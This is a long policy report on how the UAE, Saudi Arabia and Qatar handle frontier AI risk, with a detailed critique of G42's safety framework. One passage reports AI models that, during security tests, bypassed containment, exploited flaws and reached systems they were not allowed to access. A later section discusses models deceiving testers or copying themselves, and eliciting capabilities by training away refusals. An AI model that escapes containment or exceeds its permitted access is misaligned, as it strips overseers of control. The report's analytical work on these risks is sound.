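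They were not ready to accept it. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to hold more talks, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Opposition from the United States and Russia had weakened the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official who oversaw the country's mission to Mars, had come closer to the Seoul ministers' concerns in a speech in Geneva in March 2025. He urged delegates to treat AI safety and defence as a joint concern. He argued that governments could once assume only states would own dangerous technologies, but that almost everything now has both civilian and military uses. The National (2025) reported this as a warning about AI weapons falling into the wrong hands. The summit declarations do not cover military AI, so his speech is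 evidence that Emirati officials have thought about misuse by groups that no government controls.

Other official statements have been milder. Foreign trade minister Thani Al Zeyoudi represented the UAE at the meeting that launched the UN dialogue, where the theme was "responsible and inclusive" governance, according to Aletihad's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025). The president attended a session on AI strategy in November 2025, and the summary in mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers, officials* (2025) mentions AI's benefits for people and the country's position as a global hub. In June 2026 the UAE linked the safe use of AI to the environment and to the protection of women, children and disabled people, according to 24.ae's *الإمارات تؤكد التزامها بتوظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي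 لدعم التنمية والاستخدام المسؤول للتكنولوجيا*. These aims belong to the broader meaning of AI safety.

### The World Government Summit

The UAE also influences the debate through the speakers it invites to the World Government Summit, an annual meeting in Dubai for political leaders, officials and executives. Some of these speakers have been much blunter about AI than their hosts.

Elon Musk told the 2017 summit that an AI much smarter than any human would be dangerous, and he urged governments to pay close attention. Speaking by video in 2023, he called AI one of the biggest risks to civilisation and asked for safety regulation. He said regulation might slow AI down a little, and that the slowdown might be a good thing.

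OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Al Olama by video at the 2024 summit. He was less worried about killer robots than about "societal misalignments", in which widely used systems unintentionally cause terrible harm. He repeated his proposal for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and suggested that the UAE could be a place to try out rules for AI. OpenAI also needed capital, which the UAE had. Abu Dhabi created MGX the next month, and the firm invested in OpenAI later that year.

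At the 2025 summit, Musk again appeared by video with Al Olama. They discussed AI and a plan for Musk's tunnelling company to build an underground transport system in Dubai.

The summit's more technical work began in 2018 with the Global Governance of AI Roundtable, which brought together officials and researchers with the help of The Future Society, a non-profit. This work contributed to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's expert advisers held their last meeting in Dubai around the 2019 summit, and the OECD adopted the principles that May. They include one on robustness, security and safety, but are not binding. The UAE's main contribution was to host that meeting, while the OECD ran the process.

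Abu Dhabi has given critics a platform too. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist known for warning that humans could lose control of AI, spoke at the Ai Everything Global event in February 2025. The organiser's publicity quoted his view that unregulated digital technologies "can cause severe harm" (GITEX, 2025). Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the Emirati president, praised the pace of innovation on the same day.

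These invitations show that the government is willing to let foreign guests discuss catastrophic risk in public. None of the speeches appears to have led to an Emirati rule on testing models.

### How did the UAE respond to the alarm of autumn 2026?

The alarm over AI in September 2026 was a harder test because it came with a specific request to slow the development of advanced models. Resignations from American AI companies had already put the danger in the news when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the slowdown on 12 September. Altman and Musk publicly agreed.

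Emirati newspapers did not play down the call to slow AI development. Al Bayan ran the state news agency's story as *«أنثروبيك» تدعو إلى إبطاء تطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي بسبب مخاطرها على البشر* (2026), with the models' risks to humans in the headline. Gulf News ran an Agence France-Presse report, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, with a subheading about "rogue agents" that could seize the internet. In *دعوات إبطاء تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), Aletihad asked whether slowing down was a realistic option.

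The most detailed coverage came a week later in Al Bayan's feature *الذكاء الاصطناعي سباق بين سرعة التطوير وضوابط الرقابة والسلامة* (2026). It described an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited software flaws and reached parts of the company's own research systems, and also systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic had found four cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems or the internet during evaluations.

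According to the feature, the incidents had exposed problems in containing the most advanced models. They did not mean that AI was out of control in everyday use, because they had happened in security tests, some of which deliberately used weaker safeguards. Rima Semaan, who works on AI for Microsoft in the UAE, told the newspaper that development should continue under human supervision, with strict testing and suitable controls.

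Officials were more dismissive. On 6 October Al Bannai opened an AI fair in Abu Dhabi by calling talk of a slowdown "blah, blah" and saying that everyone was going ahead at full speed. He runs the Advanced Technology Research Council, the parent body of the institute that develops the Falcon models. Peljto (2026) noted in *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju* that President Donald Trump had also strongly opposed a slowdown.

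His argument has some force, since the UAE would achieve little by stopping alone. But Amodei had asked for coordination between companies and international cooperation, which are meant to deal with this problem. The race is a reason to doubt that such an agreement will succeed, but it doesn't make one unnecessary.

Al Olama gave a fuller answer on CNBC two days later. According to Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026), he described the UAE's position as "cautious optimism" and the global debate as dangerously pessimistic. He acknowledged risks but ruled out scenarios of bleak destruction. Asked about recent leaks and breaches at AI labs, he said people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do. He said the UAE would not ask companies to stop because obstructing innovation was completely the wrong approach.

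He also objected to the word "labs", arguing that it makes AI companies sound like non-profits working for the public when they are businesses seeking revenue. In his view, the debate should therefore be about holding them responsible, not about whether the technology is dangerous.

This is a fair criticism of the companies, but a government cannot decide what a developer should be responsible for without knowing what its model can do. Amodei had proposed that independent bodies evaluate models, and the UAE had accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations when it joined the Seoul statement. Al Olama could have supported that proposal while still opposing a slowdown, but Al Bayan's account of the interview does not mention it.

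Emirati officials were rejecting advice from Amodei, Altman and Musk, who run companies that Abu Dhabi partly owns through MGX. The officials may simply have found the warnings unconvincing. But a slowdown could also have left expensive data centres underused, and opposing it put the UAE on the same side as the US president, whose government approves its chip purchases. The public statements do not show which reason mattered most.

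Later in October, Al Olama told the Dubai AI Festival that AI would disrupt both the public and private sectors. At the same event, G42's chief executive spoke of the UAE's chance to export intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). In November, the newspaper The National took a firmer line on rules than Al Olama had, calling a multinational approach to regulation essential in its editorial *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).

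### What rules and public bodies does the UAE have?

In the CNBC interview, Al Olama said the UAE already had "proactive" regulations of a kind no other country had. He said they were not restrictive and ensured that AI did not get out of control or spread misinformation. Al Bayan did not name the regulations he meant.

The UAE's known rules mostly deal with matters other than catastrophic risk. MITSMR Middle East listed data governance, digital services and online safety as the areas covered. The federal data protection law of 2021 concerns personal information. In 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own civil and commercial laws, adopted a regulation on autonomous systems that process personal data. It provides for certification in high-risk cases, which makes it one of the closest things in the country to a testing requirement, but its purpose is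 to protect people's data, and it does not address whether a model could help with a biological weapon or evade human oversight.

The national AI charter of 2024 sets out 12 general principles, including safety, human oversight and accountability. Officials could use them as the basis for stricter rules, but the charter itself does not set capability thresholds, prescribe tests or impose penalties. The government also certifies AI companies, but certifying a company is not the same as testing its models for severe risks.

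In 2026 the UAE became the first Arab country to ban children under 15 from social media, which makes it harder to attribute its lack of AI testing rules to a general dislike of restrictions. More likely, the government sees harm to children as real and present, and catastrophic risk from AI as remote or exaggerated. It may also consider Emirati models too weak to need such tests.

The government would still need expertise. The UAE plans to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of government operations within two years. It has also launched an AI system to speed up the drafting and improve the quality of laws. Al Olama presented both as achievements in his UN speech, and Aletihad's account does not mention any tests that the agents must pass. A faulty or hijacked agent can seriously harm a ministry even if a foreign company built the model.

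The official safeguard is human responsibility. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, told a session at Davos in January 2026 that AI could inform decisions, but that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The principle is sound, and it is closer to the problem of losing control of AI than most Emirati speeches are. It will be difficult to apply when AI agents handle many routine decisions, unless officials have the time and technical knowledge to check them.

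Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council seems unlikely to provide that knowledge. Its purpose is to improve policy, research and infrastructure, according to The National's *AI will change the world, but it won't do so overnight* (2024), but it has acted to promote the industry by creating MGX and appointing the AI university's board. The council may consider safety in private, but it has no evident role in testing models, and its chairman also chairs G42, the company it would most need to examine.

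Like the UAE, Singapore is small and rich and has no frontier model of its own, yet it set up an AI safety institute in 2024 and joined the international network. The UAE has more computing power, a specialised AI university and a few large developers that the government could easily bring together. An institute would cost very little compared with a data centre. For now, companies such as G42 write the published capability thresholds that apply to Emirati models.

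## What do Saudi Arabia and Qatar say and do about frontier risk?

Saudi Arabia has no AI law, but it has a voluntary national method for rating AI risks. The method covers general-purpose models and includes a "catastrophic" rating, but it has no instructions for testing a model for dangerous abilities. There is much less evidence on Qatar, and the few known statements from its officials and its national AI company are too general to show what they think about catastrophic risk.

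### SDAIA's principles and guidelines

The Saudi data authority, SDAIA, issued its first AI ethics principles in 2022. The seven current principles are fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. The second version holds designers, sellers, buyers and owners of AI systems ethically responsible for harm, according to Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. SDAIA may measure how committed an organisation is to the principles and recommend improvements.

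The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Saudi Arabia*, describes SDAIA as the regulator, supervisor and enforcer under these principles, but SDAIA has little to enforce. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* explains that SDAIA's AI guidelines are binding only if another law, such as the personal data law, gives them force.

The guidelines on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) cover everyday problems. The version for the public deals with bias, invented facts and deepfakes. The version for government bodies requires a person to review every output and prohibits entering restricted data into the systems. These rules are sensible for office use, but they would not help an official decide whether a new model was safe to release.

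SDAIA has also studied how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform tasks about as well as people. According to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, the study raised concerns about rapid advances without adequate regulation and noted that no country had rules specifically for AGI. The experts it cited predicted dates for AGI ranging from 2030 to 2060. The newspaper's short summary does not mention weapons or AI that resists correction, though the study itself may.

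In 2025 another Saudi agency, the Research, Development and Innovation Authority, made building a national AGI by 2050 one of its three "moonshot" goals, according to Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals*. By the earliest forecasts in SDAIA's study, others would build AGI 20 years before then.

SDAIA's staff must know about the worst-case risks, because the authority advises on the International AI Safety Report, but Saudi publicity has covered those risks only partly. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia contributes to preparing first international report on AI safety* began its list of the main risks with job losses and energy use. A year later, Al Riyadh Daily came closer to the worst cases by mentioning the need for research to keep AI systems under effective human oversight.

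### How the national risk framework treats catastrophe

The most relevant Saudi document is SDAIA's National AI Risk Management Framework. It applies to public and private organisations in every sector and covers general-purpose models such as large language models. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia’s AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates its publication to April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* dates its adoption to 14 July.

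An organisation first lists what could go wrong under seven headings. Gowling WLG's examples of "harmful use" include disinformation, spying, fraud and cyberattacks, but not biological or chemical weapons. Loss of human control comes under "human-machine interaction", alongside over-reliance and too much trust, so SDAIA may have been thinking of staff who stop checking a system's work rather than a system that evades them. The safety heading is closer to the concerns of the ministers in Seoul because it includes unintended behaviour by systems and risks from several systems working together.

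The organisation then multiplies the likelihood of each risk by its impact, with each on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Chance per year | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact | Catastrophic impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare (under 1%) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely (1–10%) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely (10–50%) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
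| Near-certain (50% or more) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

Catastrophic impact, the highest level on the scale, means a threat to public safety, a loss of basic rights or a large leak of sensitive data. This threshold is much lower than mass death.

The multiplication causes a bigger problem, because a catastrophe with less than a 1% chance of happening in a year counts as a medium risk, and only one with at least a 50% chance gets the top rating. A system with a 0.5% chance each year of causing a million deaths, an average of 5,000 deaths a year, would be rated medium. SDAIA gives the same rating to all eight risks in its worked example, in which a government agency uses a language model to draft memos and meeting summaries and a person checks everything.

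Many organisations use grids like this, which work well enough for choosing office software but badly for rare disasters. Frontier developers can avoid the problem by using capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which do not require estimating how often disasters will happen.

SDAIA's method allows an organisation to limit or stop a system, and a cautious organisation could do so after a medium score. But the framework has no benchmarks or rules for testing models, and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) describes it as non-binding.

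### Will Saudi Arabia make binding rules?

SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 and called for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks, according to Arab News (*SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks*, 2024). Two years later, Saudi Arabia had no AI-specific law, and CMS found no announced plan to write one.

SDAIA has instead drafted a Responsible AI Policy, which was open for public comment from 3 April to 3 May 2026. It would apply to anyone who develops, uses or publishes AI applications in the kingdom. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) describes four levels of risk, from low to critical, with registration for certain applications and audits for high-risk systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes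 consultation*, developers would have to watermark all AI outputs, use varied data to reduce bias and make it easier to see how a model reaches its decisions.

The audits could become real outside testing if SDAIA told auditors to look for dangerous abilities. These accounts of the draft include no such instruction, and no threshold at which a developer would have to withhold a model. They also leave unclear whether "critical" refers to what a model can do or to where people use it, such as in a hospital.

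It is unclear whether the policy is in force. In July, DGA Group listed it among recent policies without calling it a draft, though it described several others that way. In September, OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, still listed it as proposed or under development. The entry classed it as binding, with supporting regulations and compliance mechanisms still to come.

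DGA Group expects binding rules to follow the voluntary ones, but the Saudi government is also pushing hard for AI adoption. The cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, and SDAIA has drafted an "AI-First" policy that would make adopting AI a top priority for government bodies.

### Riyadh's Global AI Summit and the charter for the Islamic world

SDAIA organises the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, which is separate from the series that began at Bletchley. The summit's main output on risk is the Riyadh charter, which SDAIA launched in September 2024 with the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO). All 53 of ICESCO's member states approved it in March 2025, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). The members include the UAE and Qatar, so all three Gulf states have accepted the charter.

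ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a briefing for education ministers, describes the charter's principles, which include human control over AI systems, compensation for people harmed by AI, and "precautionary prudence", which means introducing AI cautiously to avoid unintended harm. A government could use these ideas to justify strict rules on frontier models, but the charter recommends training, digital literacy, research networks and a yearly conference of ministers.

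The briefing names the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up in California in 2017, as one of the charter's models. Those principles explicitly call for planning against catastrophic or existential risks, but ICESCO's description of the charter includes nothing similar. The charter's drafters worried more that the Islamic world would receive only 2% of AI's benefits by 2030 and that technology might erode Islamic identity. At the launch, ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, spoke of the challenge to human creativity and original research (ICESCO, 2024).

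In December 2025 SDAIA and ICESCO signed an agreement to put the charter into effect. The seven principles listed by ICESCO (2025) are the ones SDAIA uses at home. Persuading 53 countries to adopt its vocabulary for AI is a diplomatic success for Saudi Arabia, but that vocabulary has no terms for dangerous capabilities or for tests to find them.

Saudi Arabia's communications ministry (MCIT) issued the Riyadh Declaration in December 2024. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration* reports that the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, spoke about unequal access to data and computing power, and about making algorithms fairer and more reliable.

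Riyadh also has the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), which works under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. ICAIRE's director, Abdulrahman Habib, spoke at a 2024 workshop on the charter. He was also SDAIA's deputy chief strategy officer at the time, so the centre is not independent of SDAIA. ICAIRE's known work is on ethics and governance, and it has no evident role in testing models.

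SDAIA hosted UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics from 14 to 17 September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026). The forum opened two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. An article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, *194 دولة تجتمع في الرياض لتحويل مبادئ الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سياسات* (2026), had already linked the forum to growing warnings that the most advanced systems might outgrow traditional oversight.

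The Saudi AI chief urged delegates at a UNESCO forum to turn shared principles into action (Hassan, 2026, *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*). ICAIRE focused more on the kingdom's reputation, saying that hosting the forum confirmed Riyadh's "advanced standing" in AI governance (Hassan, 2026, *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*).

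### The draft law on foreign data centres

In April 2025 the Saudi regulator for telecoms and cloud computing published a draft Global AI Hub Law. O'Connell points out in *KSA* that the draft is about data centres and mentions AI only in its title.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would allow "data embassies", which are data centres on Saudi soil that operate under another country's laws, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). There would be three types: private, extended and virtual hubs. A foreign government would run only the private type by itself, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). Each data embassy would need an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the guest country. If the agreement ended, the guest country would have 120 days to retrieve its data, EnterpriseAM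 reported.

Such a law could attract governments and companies that want Saudi land and electricity without Saudi jurisdiction over their data. It would not regulate AI systems or how developers manage their models. If someone trained a frontier model in one of these centres, the safety rules would depend mostly on the guest country. Strict rules there could provide more protection than Saudi Arabia now offers, but if the guest country were permissive, there might be no government checking the model.

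The draft was still not law in the spring of 2026, according to CMS.

### What has Humain published about safety?

Humain did not exist in May 2024, when G42 and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so it was not among those that promised to publish a safety framework. Its statements about its Arabic model, Allam, are mostly about data protection and culture.

In August 2025, Humain released a chat app and a version of Allam with 34 billion parameters, or weights. In the announcement, HUMAIN (2025) stressed that the app complied with Saudi data law and ran entirely on servers in the kingdom. More than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators had helped refine the model, and the Canadian AI company Cohere had checked its score on a test of general knowledge. The announcement does not mention any tests for dangerous abilities or explain how Humain protects the model's weights.

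Other statements have a similar emphasis. Ismail (2025) writes in *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model* that Allam has "cultural and political safeguards" for the region. These presumably limit what the model will say on sensitive subjects, which has little to do with preventing mass harm. In Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier*, Humain's Yaser Al-Onaizan called data protection and privacy "fundamental requirements".

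*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* tested the model through Humain's chat app and reports high performance on safety, dialects and reasoning. The results are therefore evidence of how the finished product behaves, but not of what a thief could do with the weights after removing the safeguards. Microsoft's *ALLaM 2 7b instruct*, which documents a smaller, earlier version of Allam, requires developers to carry out thorough safety evaluations themselves.

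None of these documents is a safety framework. This does not prove that Humain lacks one, because most of them are launch publicity and interviews, where a company would rarely set out such a policy. Humain also has security obligations to the US government as a condition of buying chips.

The lack of published tests for dangerous abilities may not matter much for Allam, because it is a small model by 2026 standards and unlikely to give a novice much help with a weapon. Humain's data centres are a more serious concern, because they are meant to serve outside customers whose models could be far more capable. A published policy on who may train models there and how Humain would protect those models' weights would be more useful than another test of Allam's Arabic.

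National rules may eventually cover part of this. Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority took comments until 5 August 2026 on its draft *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines*, which deal with defending AI systems, recovering from attacks and managing suppliers.

### Qatar's strategy and diplomacy

Qatar's communications ministry has a national AI strategy. When ICESCO reviewed its members' AI documents in 2024, it separated ethics statements from national strategies, which it considered mainly industrial and economic plans. ICESCO praised Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Malaysia and Jordan for having frameworks for putting their ethical principles into practice. It did not include Qatar, though Qatar may have done more since. In September 2024, for instance, its central bank issued a guideline on AI for the financial firms it licenses, but it covers how those firms use AI, not how developers build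 it.

Qai, which is only about a year old, has said little about safety beyond its chairman's general remark about a responsible transformation.

In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of scholars of Islamic law, met in Doha under the patronage of Qatar's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani. The five-day conference included a session on "Artificial Intelligence: Rulings, Controls, and Ethics", where AlMalik presented the Riyadh charter, according to ICESCO (2025). The prime minister was patron of the whole conference, so his patronage is not evidence of his views on AI.

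Qatar is better known for mediation, including between the United States and the Taliban and between Israel and Hamas. That experience could be valuable if rival powers ever negotiated limits on frontier AI, since they would need a host they both trusted. It is unclear whether Qatar has offered to host such talks. Joining the US-led Pax Silica may have made it harder for Qatar to appear neutral between the United States and China.

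### How do the two states compare?

| | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the government name catastrophic risk? | Yes, in the Bletchley Declaration; at home, mainly as a rating that also covers large data leaks | Not in the few statements known |
| Is anyone responsible for it? | SDAIA oversees AI in general, with no known unit for severe risks | Unclear |
| Does any rule bind a developer? | Yes, on personal data and cybersecurity; none known on severe risks | None known on severe risks |

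Saudi Arabia's main advantage is that one authority, SDAIA, is already responsible for regulating and overseeing AI. The crown prince could order it to test models for dangerous abilities. But SDAIA is also supposed to promote the industry, and it helped build Allam, so a separate testing body, or outside evaluators of the kind ministers discussed in Seoul, would be more credible.

Qatar needs such a body less as long as Qai mostly invests in infrastructure. The need would grow if customers began training frontier models in Qatari data centres, and conditions would be easier to set before those customers moved in.

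## What does G42's safety framework commit the company to?

G42 has promised to test whether its models could help with biological weapons or automate cyberattacks. It does not track loss of control as a danger. If it cannot make a dangerous model safe enough, it must restrict the model's release or pause further development. G42 published these promises in its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. They are detailed for a company that has not built a frontier model. One study ranked them third among those of twelve developers, but the organisation that produced the ranking had helped write the framework.

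### The two dangers

G42 agreed to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the main clauses of G42's framework next to those of eleven other companies. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

A model crosses G42's biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice. It also crosses the threshold if it helps design new biological weapons that could do substantially more damage than existing ones.

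A model reaches G42's cyber threshold when it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage, whether or not the targets are protected.

Both definitions leave a lot to the testers' judgment. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar biological threshold, but it compared what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money, up to a year and no initial expertise. G42's definition has no such baseline, so two careful testers could disagree about whether a model's advice goes far enough beyond a textbook to count.

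G42's framework sets no separate threshold for chemical weapons, although the ministers in Seoul had named them alongside biological ones. But the framework's stronger safeguards are also meant to block advice on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

G42 also mentioned biological design tools, which are specialised AI programs for designing things such as proteins. It acknowledged that testing of these tools was less well researched than testing of language models, and called it "critical" to develop measures for them over time. Including them is sensible because they are not chatbots, so a chatbot's refusals do not prevent their misuse.

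### How does G42 test a model?

G42 promised to evaluate its models throughout their life. It starts with tests that need few resources and moves on to more demanding ones only if there is still doubt.

The preliminary tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, some public and some G42's own. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is known to be below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. For example, if the other model scores 60% on a virology test, G42 would presume this of a model that scores 45% but not of one that scores 70%. If the preliminary tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 must study the model in depth.

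This shortcut is reasonable for a company whose models are mostly well behind the frontier, because hiring a team of biologists to test every small Arabic model would be wasteful. METR noted that some companies without frontier models had promised intensive tests only once their models came close to frontier performance. It quoted the policies of G42, Microsoft and the coding company Magic as examples.

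But the shortcut could miss a model that was trained specially for biology and is good at a dangerous task the benchmark leaves out. The comparison also needs an outside model that is clearly safe, so G42 cannot use the 2025 models whose developers could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. It has to compare its own models with older or weaker ones.

The in-depth tests include capability elicitation, which means trying to get the best possible performance out of a model. Testers can improve their prompts, give the model software tools or train it further so that it stops refusing requests. Elicitation matters because a model that declines to discuss pathogens may still have the knowledge.

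G42 added that it "may" test models built for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language. A firm promise would have been more useful, because safeguards that work in English could fail in Arabic, and G42 is better placed than most American developers to test for this.

### What are the four levels of protection?

Test results determine how much protection a model needs. G42 set four levels of deployment safeguards, meant to stop customers from misusing a released product, and four levels of security, meant to stop thieves from taking the model weights. The deployment safeguards work only if the security does, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

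| Level | Goal of the deployment safeguards | Goal of the weight security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic protection for models with minimal dangerous abilities | Nothing new needed |
| 2 | Even a determined person cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft is highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups |
| 3 | Withstand sophisticated attempts at misuse | Withstand concerted attempts at theft with state support |
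| 4 | Withstand concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Withstand concerted attempts at theft with state support |

A summary on G42's website lists some of the safeguards. At level 2, G42 would monitor use in real time, filter prompts and control who can access the model weights. Level 3 adds a gradual release, encryption and a rule that several people must approve access to the weights. For level 4, the summary mentions only "maximum" measures.

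The top two security levels have almost the same goal, so it is unclear what G42 would have to do to move from one to the other. This may not matter for years, since a model would first have to be dangerous enough to need level 3.

Level 2 is already very ambitious. It is supposed to make theft highly unlikely even when a state sponsors the thieves. For a model that could help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind's policy at the time recommended a lower standard, the second step on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. That step is meant to stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. G42 would therefore be promising stronger security than Google DeepMind for a comparable danger. It is more likely that G42 chose an impressive goal without working out how hard it would be to reach.

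The summary mentions possible open-source release at level 1. This makes the first round of tests more important, because if G42 released a model it had wrongly presumed harmless, it could not recall the weights.

### What happens if a model crosses the biological threshold?

For example, G42 might train a large Arabic and English model for hospitals and research laboratories. If the model scored higher on biology benchmarks than any model known to be below the threshold, G42 could not presume that it was also below the threshold and would begin in-depth tests. Testers would train away the model's refusals and connect it to laboratory software. If they found that it could guide someone with introductory biology through the steps of making a weapon, the model would have crossed the threshold.

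G42 must now raise its protection, apparently to level 2. The framework gives level 3 as an example of what the next, more advanced threshold would require, which implies that the existing one requires level 2. At that level, G42 would have to show that even a determined user could not reliably get weapons advice from the product, and that outsiders would be highly unlikely to steal the weights.

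G42 must restrict the model's deployment if the deployment safeguards are not good enough, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if the security is not good enough. The word "must" in both rules is firmer than the language in some other companies' policies.

Taken literally, however, each failure triggers only its own consequence. If the safeguards against misuse worked but the weights were poorly protected, G42 would have to stop making the model more capable, but the existing weights would still be dangerous and easy to steal. Anthropic's policy at the time went further by saying the company would delete the weights if it could not secure them by other means. The rule on deployment is also loose, because "restricted" could mean withdrawing the model or only limiting it to approved customers.

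G42 would then have to update the framework and define the next threshold, with stronger protection such as level 3. Until it does, levels 3 and 4 have descriptions but no agreed starting point, so nobody outside G42 can say in advance what a model would have to do to need them. The framework sets no deadline for this update, so G42 could in theory keep improving a model at level 2 while still drafting the next threshold.

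### Who decides?

The framework gives oversight to a Frontier AI Governance Board. At publication, G42 (2025) named four members, all its own officials: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who leads the board; Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk; and Martin Edelman, the general counsel. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that develops AI models, so he had a business interest in releasing the kind of product his board was supposed to examine.

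The board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates possible breaches of the framework and plans for incidents. It reports serious breaches to G42's Executive Leadership Committee. That committee also approves changes to the framework, so the managers the rules are meant to restrain can rewrite them. At Anthropic, by comparison, the company's directors had to approve changes, in consultation with a separate trust.

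*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies by the non-profit SaferAI, lists several other promises. G42 promised internal reports on its capability tests at least every six months and annual external audits of whether it follows the framework. Employees can report concerns anonymously. G42 also said it would consult outside experts on its tests and safeguards, but only "as deemed appropriate".

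G42 promised to give the UAE government more detailed information than it gives the public. This is a weaker check on the company than it would be in many other countries, because G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser and the country has no known body for testing models.

All these rules apply to G42's own models. They do not obviously cover models that customers such as OpenAI may run in data centres G42 builds, though US chip export rules impose separate security conditions there.

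### Why is loss of control missing?

G42 said in its press release that the framework had thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and "autonomous decision-making risks". The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) listed "autonomous operations in specialised fields" among the areas G42 would examine. A reader of either would think G42 had three thresholds, including one for systems that act on their own.

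G42's framework covers only two dangers, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, according to METR. The summary on G42's website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", so the framework does not track loss of control.

The press release may simply be careless, since not all of its errors made G42 look better. It also left out the promise to pause development, one of the strongest in the framework. But the mistake about autonomy matters because most of the other companies had already addressed such risks. Of the twelve policies in METR's survey, eight covered loss of control, autonomous models or the automation of AI research. Meta's policy, like G42's, covered none of these.

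If a G42 model learned to deceive its testers or copy itself to another computer, neither ability would trigger stronger protection unless the model also crossed the biological or cyber threshold. The framework could still help in some cases. A model that escapes human control would probably need to be good at hacking, so it might cross the cyber threshold, and strong security makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights as well as for a thief to take them. But tests of hacking ability don't measure whether a model obeys its operators.

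The ministers in Seoul, including the UAE's, had described deception and self-copying as severe risks nine months before G42 published its framework. G42's press release also invoked the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about loss of control, yet G42 left that subject for later. It may have thought its models were too weak for this to be urgent, which was probably true in 2025. But the same argument would apply to biological weapons, for which G42 did set a threshold.

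### How does the framework compare with others?

METR's survey looked for nine elements that it had first identified in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- deployment safeguards
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- full elicitation of a model's abilities
- timing of evaluations
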